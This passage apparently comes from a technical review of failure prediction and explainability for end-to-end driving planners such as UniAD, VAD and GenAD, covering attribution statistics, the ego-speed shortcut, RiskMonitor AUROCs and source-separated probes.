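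The figures for the other two planners look odd. On GenAD, the ten variables together had a collision AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, although ego speed alone reached 0.648. A fitted combination that includes ego speed should do about as well as that. Missing values or a poor fit may explain the gap, but whatever the cause, it makes attribution's large lead over the scene variables on GenAD less certain.

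### Predicting failure without finding the right car

No result based only on the entropy, spatial variance and Gini coefficient of the attribution can show that the planner relied on a cyclist, because these numbers don't depend on where in the image the attribution lies. If all the attribution in the front camera image lay on a cyclist, moving the whole pattern, unchanged in shape, onto an empty stretch of pavement in the same image would leave all three numbers the same.

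The statistics could predict failures for other reasons. In a turn, the side cameras probably matter more and path errors probably grow, so the balance between cameras could predict errors even if the planner relied on the right cars. The ten variables don't account for turns. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out the curvature of the planned path because it was too close to the outcome they wanted to predict. The variables don't measure darkness or rain either.

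Some faults in a planner may also not show up in the statistics. If it relied on parked cars in every scene, whether its plan was good or bad, its attribution might look much the same throughout, with no sign of a problem.

Yang and colleagues caution against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as proof of safety. A sensible use of the statistics is to choose which recordings to examine first. In those recordings, an engineer can compute per-car scores, compare them with an expectation sheet written beforehand, and paint over the cars one at a time.

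### The ego vehicle's own motion as a shortcut

UniAD's dependence on speed fits a known shortcut. Many camera planners also receive ego status, meaning the vehicle's own speed, acceleration or recent path. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that ego status alone was enough to match the best published results on nuScenes. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) summarises the same study as showing that planners' scores hardly change when the perception input is removed.

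These results come from open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with what the human driver did, without carrying out the plan. Such tests are easy to pass when the driving is steady. If the ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and the driver slows gently, at 0.2 metres per second squared, a planner that assumes constant speed is off by 0.9 metres after three seconds, which is less than UniAD's average error of 1.65 metres at that point. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* gives the imbalance of nuScenes as one reason for the result.

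Ego motion can also reveal a hazard. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the recorded speeds reflect that reaction, and a planner that continues the braking will appear to stop for a pedestrian it never detected. Throttle position raised the same concern in the driver-assistance model. Speed is still a legitimate input, because a safe plan depends on how quickly the car can stop, but the planner should not use it as a substitute for observing the traffic.

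An attribution map of the images can't reveal that a planner barely uses its cameras once the scores have been rescaled to add up to 1. If blanking all six cameras moves the path by only 0.1 metres, the map spreads that 0.1 metres over the pixels and can look just as convincing as a map for a planner that depends on its cameras. The engineer should therefore report the total effect of the images next to the map. Because blank images are unusual inputs, swapping in images from another drive at the same speed is also a useful test. Changing the speed while keeping the images fixed tests how much the planner relies on speed. According to *MAP* (2025), planners that use only past ego status get much worse when that status is slightly off.

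The shortcut works much less well in closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car follows its plan and must continue from wherever that takes it. In open-loop testing on nuScenes, UniAD's plans collide in about 0.3% of cases by the UniAD paper's own measure. Xiong and colleagues ran UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic camera images of three types of dangerous encounter, and its crash rate averaged 63.9% across the three types. These encounters are much more dangerous than ordinary driving, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the open-loop rate gave little indication of how often UniAD would crash in the simulator.

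*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) introduces AdaptiveAD, a planner with one branch that uses the scene without ego status and another driven by ego status, and reports much less reliance on ego status as a shortcut. *S2Planner* (2026) still combines three front cameras with speed, acceleration and past positions, but calls its model a camera-and-ego-state planner, so engineers at least know that images aren't its only source of information.

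### Estimating risk from the planner's own representations

Painting over pixels is unnecessary if a risk estimator reads the planner's internal representations, where the planner has already separated the road users from the background. Xiong and colleagues built RiskMonitor this way. They also trained a simpler network that receives only the representation of the plan and none of the representations of other road users. These are the AUROCs of the three estimators:

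| Planner and test | Plan only | Plan and agents | Plan, agents and their geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, nuScenes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| VAD, nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GenAD, nuScenes | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SparseDrive, nuScenes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| UniAD, NeuroNCAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The plan-only network reaches an AUROC of 0.81 without receiving any cars as input, so a score that high doesn't show that an estimator recognises dangerous cars. The network still gets some information about the scene indirectly, because the planner had already processed the scene when it formed the plan. But it may be relying on something as general as the type of manoeuvre. On UniAD, adding the agents improved the AUROC by only 1.4 percentage points, which is within the noise.

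In NeuroNCAP, where every scenario is dangerous, the plan-only network fell to 0.64. Xiong and colleagues trained the estimators from scratch for this test and had only 14 scenes, so the figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.41 to 0.79), but the gap between the plan-only network and the other two was larger than chance would explain. This suggests that checking an estimator only on ordinary driving can hide how little it relies on information about other road users.

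The version with geometry computes a score for each agent and adds the largest one to the rest of the estimate. That score belongs to a particular car, so it is easy to compare with an expectation sheet. But the rest of the estimate also uses all the agents, so that car may not be the one that caused the alarm.

Scoring the cars that a planner detected cannot reveal a car that it missed. Undetected objects were involved in 10.6% to 20.7% of the plans labelled as collisions. With the alarm threshold set so that 10% of harmless plans caused a false alarm, the version with geometry caught 78.8% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected objects. For VAD, it caught 69.8% of collisions with detected objects and 75.0% of those with undetected objects. One likely reason for the difference between the two planners is that UniAD passes on only the agents it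 tracks.

### A probe with separate sources

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another network's internal representations while that network stays unchanged. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a planner would fail within two seconds. Failures include colliding, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route. The probe keeps information from three sources separate: other road users (actors), the ego vehicle's motion and intended manoeuvre, and the map.

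Each source has its own set of weights. An element x from source s, such as one car, gets the score

ℓ = w_s · x + b_s

and the probe combines the scores of all N elements into one risk:

risk = σ( log( (1/N) Σ exp(ℓ) ) )

This keeps the risk high even when only one element is dangerous. If one of ten elements scores 4 and the other nine score −2, the risk is 0.85, whereas a plain average of the scores would give 0.20. However, harmless elements still lower the risk, which falls to 0.74 if ten more elements with a score of −2 are added.

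In CARLA, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 across three planners. Liang and colleagues then removed sources on one of them, DriveTransformer, in two ways. They trained new probes on fewer sources, and separately deleted sources from the finished probe. The two experiments used different routes, so the AUROCs are comparable only within a column:

| Sources | New probe trained on these sources | Finished probe, other sources deleted |
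|---|---|---|
| Actors, ego and map | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Ego and map | 0.813 | 0.785 |
| Actors and map | 0.784 | 0.716 |
| Actors and ego | 0.821 | 0.804 |
| Actors only | 0.812 | not tested |
| Ego only | 0.795 | not tested |
| Map only | 0.784 | not tested |

Deleting the ego source reduces the finished probe's performance most, and deleting the map hardly matters. But a new probe trained on actors alone does slightly better than one trained on the ego source alone, so the finished probe's reliance on the ego source doesn't mean that the actors contain less information about danger. This reliance also isn't necessarily the shortcut found in open-loop tests. The ego source includes the manoeuvre the planner intends, and an unsafe turn is a good reason to expect a failure.

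The map-only probe's result is more surprising. A description of lanes and stop lines contains no cars, yet it predicts failures with an AUROC of 0.784. This may be because most failures happen at junctions. Alternatively, the map elements may also describe the traffic by the time the probe receives them, since DriveTransformer repeatedly exchanges information between its actor, map and planning representations.

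### Does separating the sources give better grounds?

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, from intrinsic ones, which are part of the model's design. A risk estimator is easier to check when its inputs come from separate sources. An engineer can then delete one actor or all of them without painting over part of an image or matching regions to cars, and rerunning the probe takes only milliseconds.

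Separating the scores by source doesn't guarantee that each score reflects only the source it is named after. "Map", for example, describes where the planner stored a piece of information, which may have come from a car. An engineer could test this by removing a car from the simulated scene, running the whole planner again, and checking whether the map score changes. Liang and colleagues also say that the source scores don't add up to the alarm, so they can't be read as shares of the risk.

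AdaptiveAD's separation is stronger because it is inside the planner. The scene branch never receives ego status, so we know without attribution that it can't copy the recorded speed. This rules out only that one shortcut, and the branch could still rely on parked cars or road width, so it needs the same deletion tests as any other model.

### What a planner encodes and what it uses

A probe shows that a planner's representations contain information that predicts failure, but not that the planner uses this information to choose its path. The probe learns its own weights, and the planner may combine the same representations differently. Liang and colleagues accept this limit, describing their source scores as associations and saying that causal attribution needs interventions.

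One such intervention would remove a single car's representation inside the planner and let the planner finish its calculation. Another would shift that representation in the direction w_s that raises the probe's risk score. If the score rises and the planned path stays the same, the planner encodes the information but probably doesn't use it to avoid danger. A large shift may create a representation that no real scene would produce, so the shift should be no larger than the differences between real scenes.

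Xiong and colleagues describe a simulated encounter that shows why the distinction matters. UniAD had detected a road user approaching from the side, and RiskMonitor used UniAD's representations to correctly predict a collision, but UniAD still planned to drive straight ahead.
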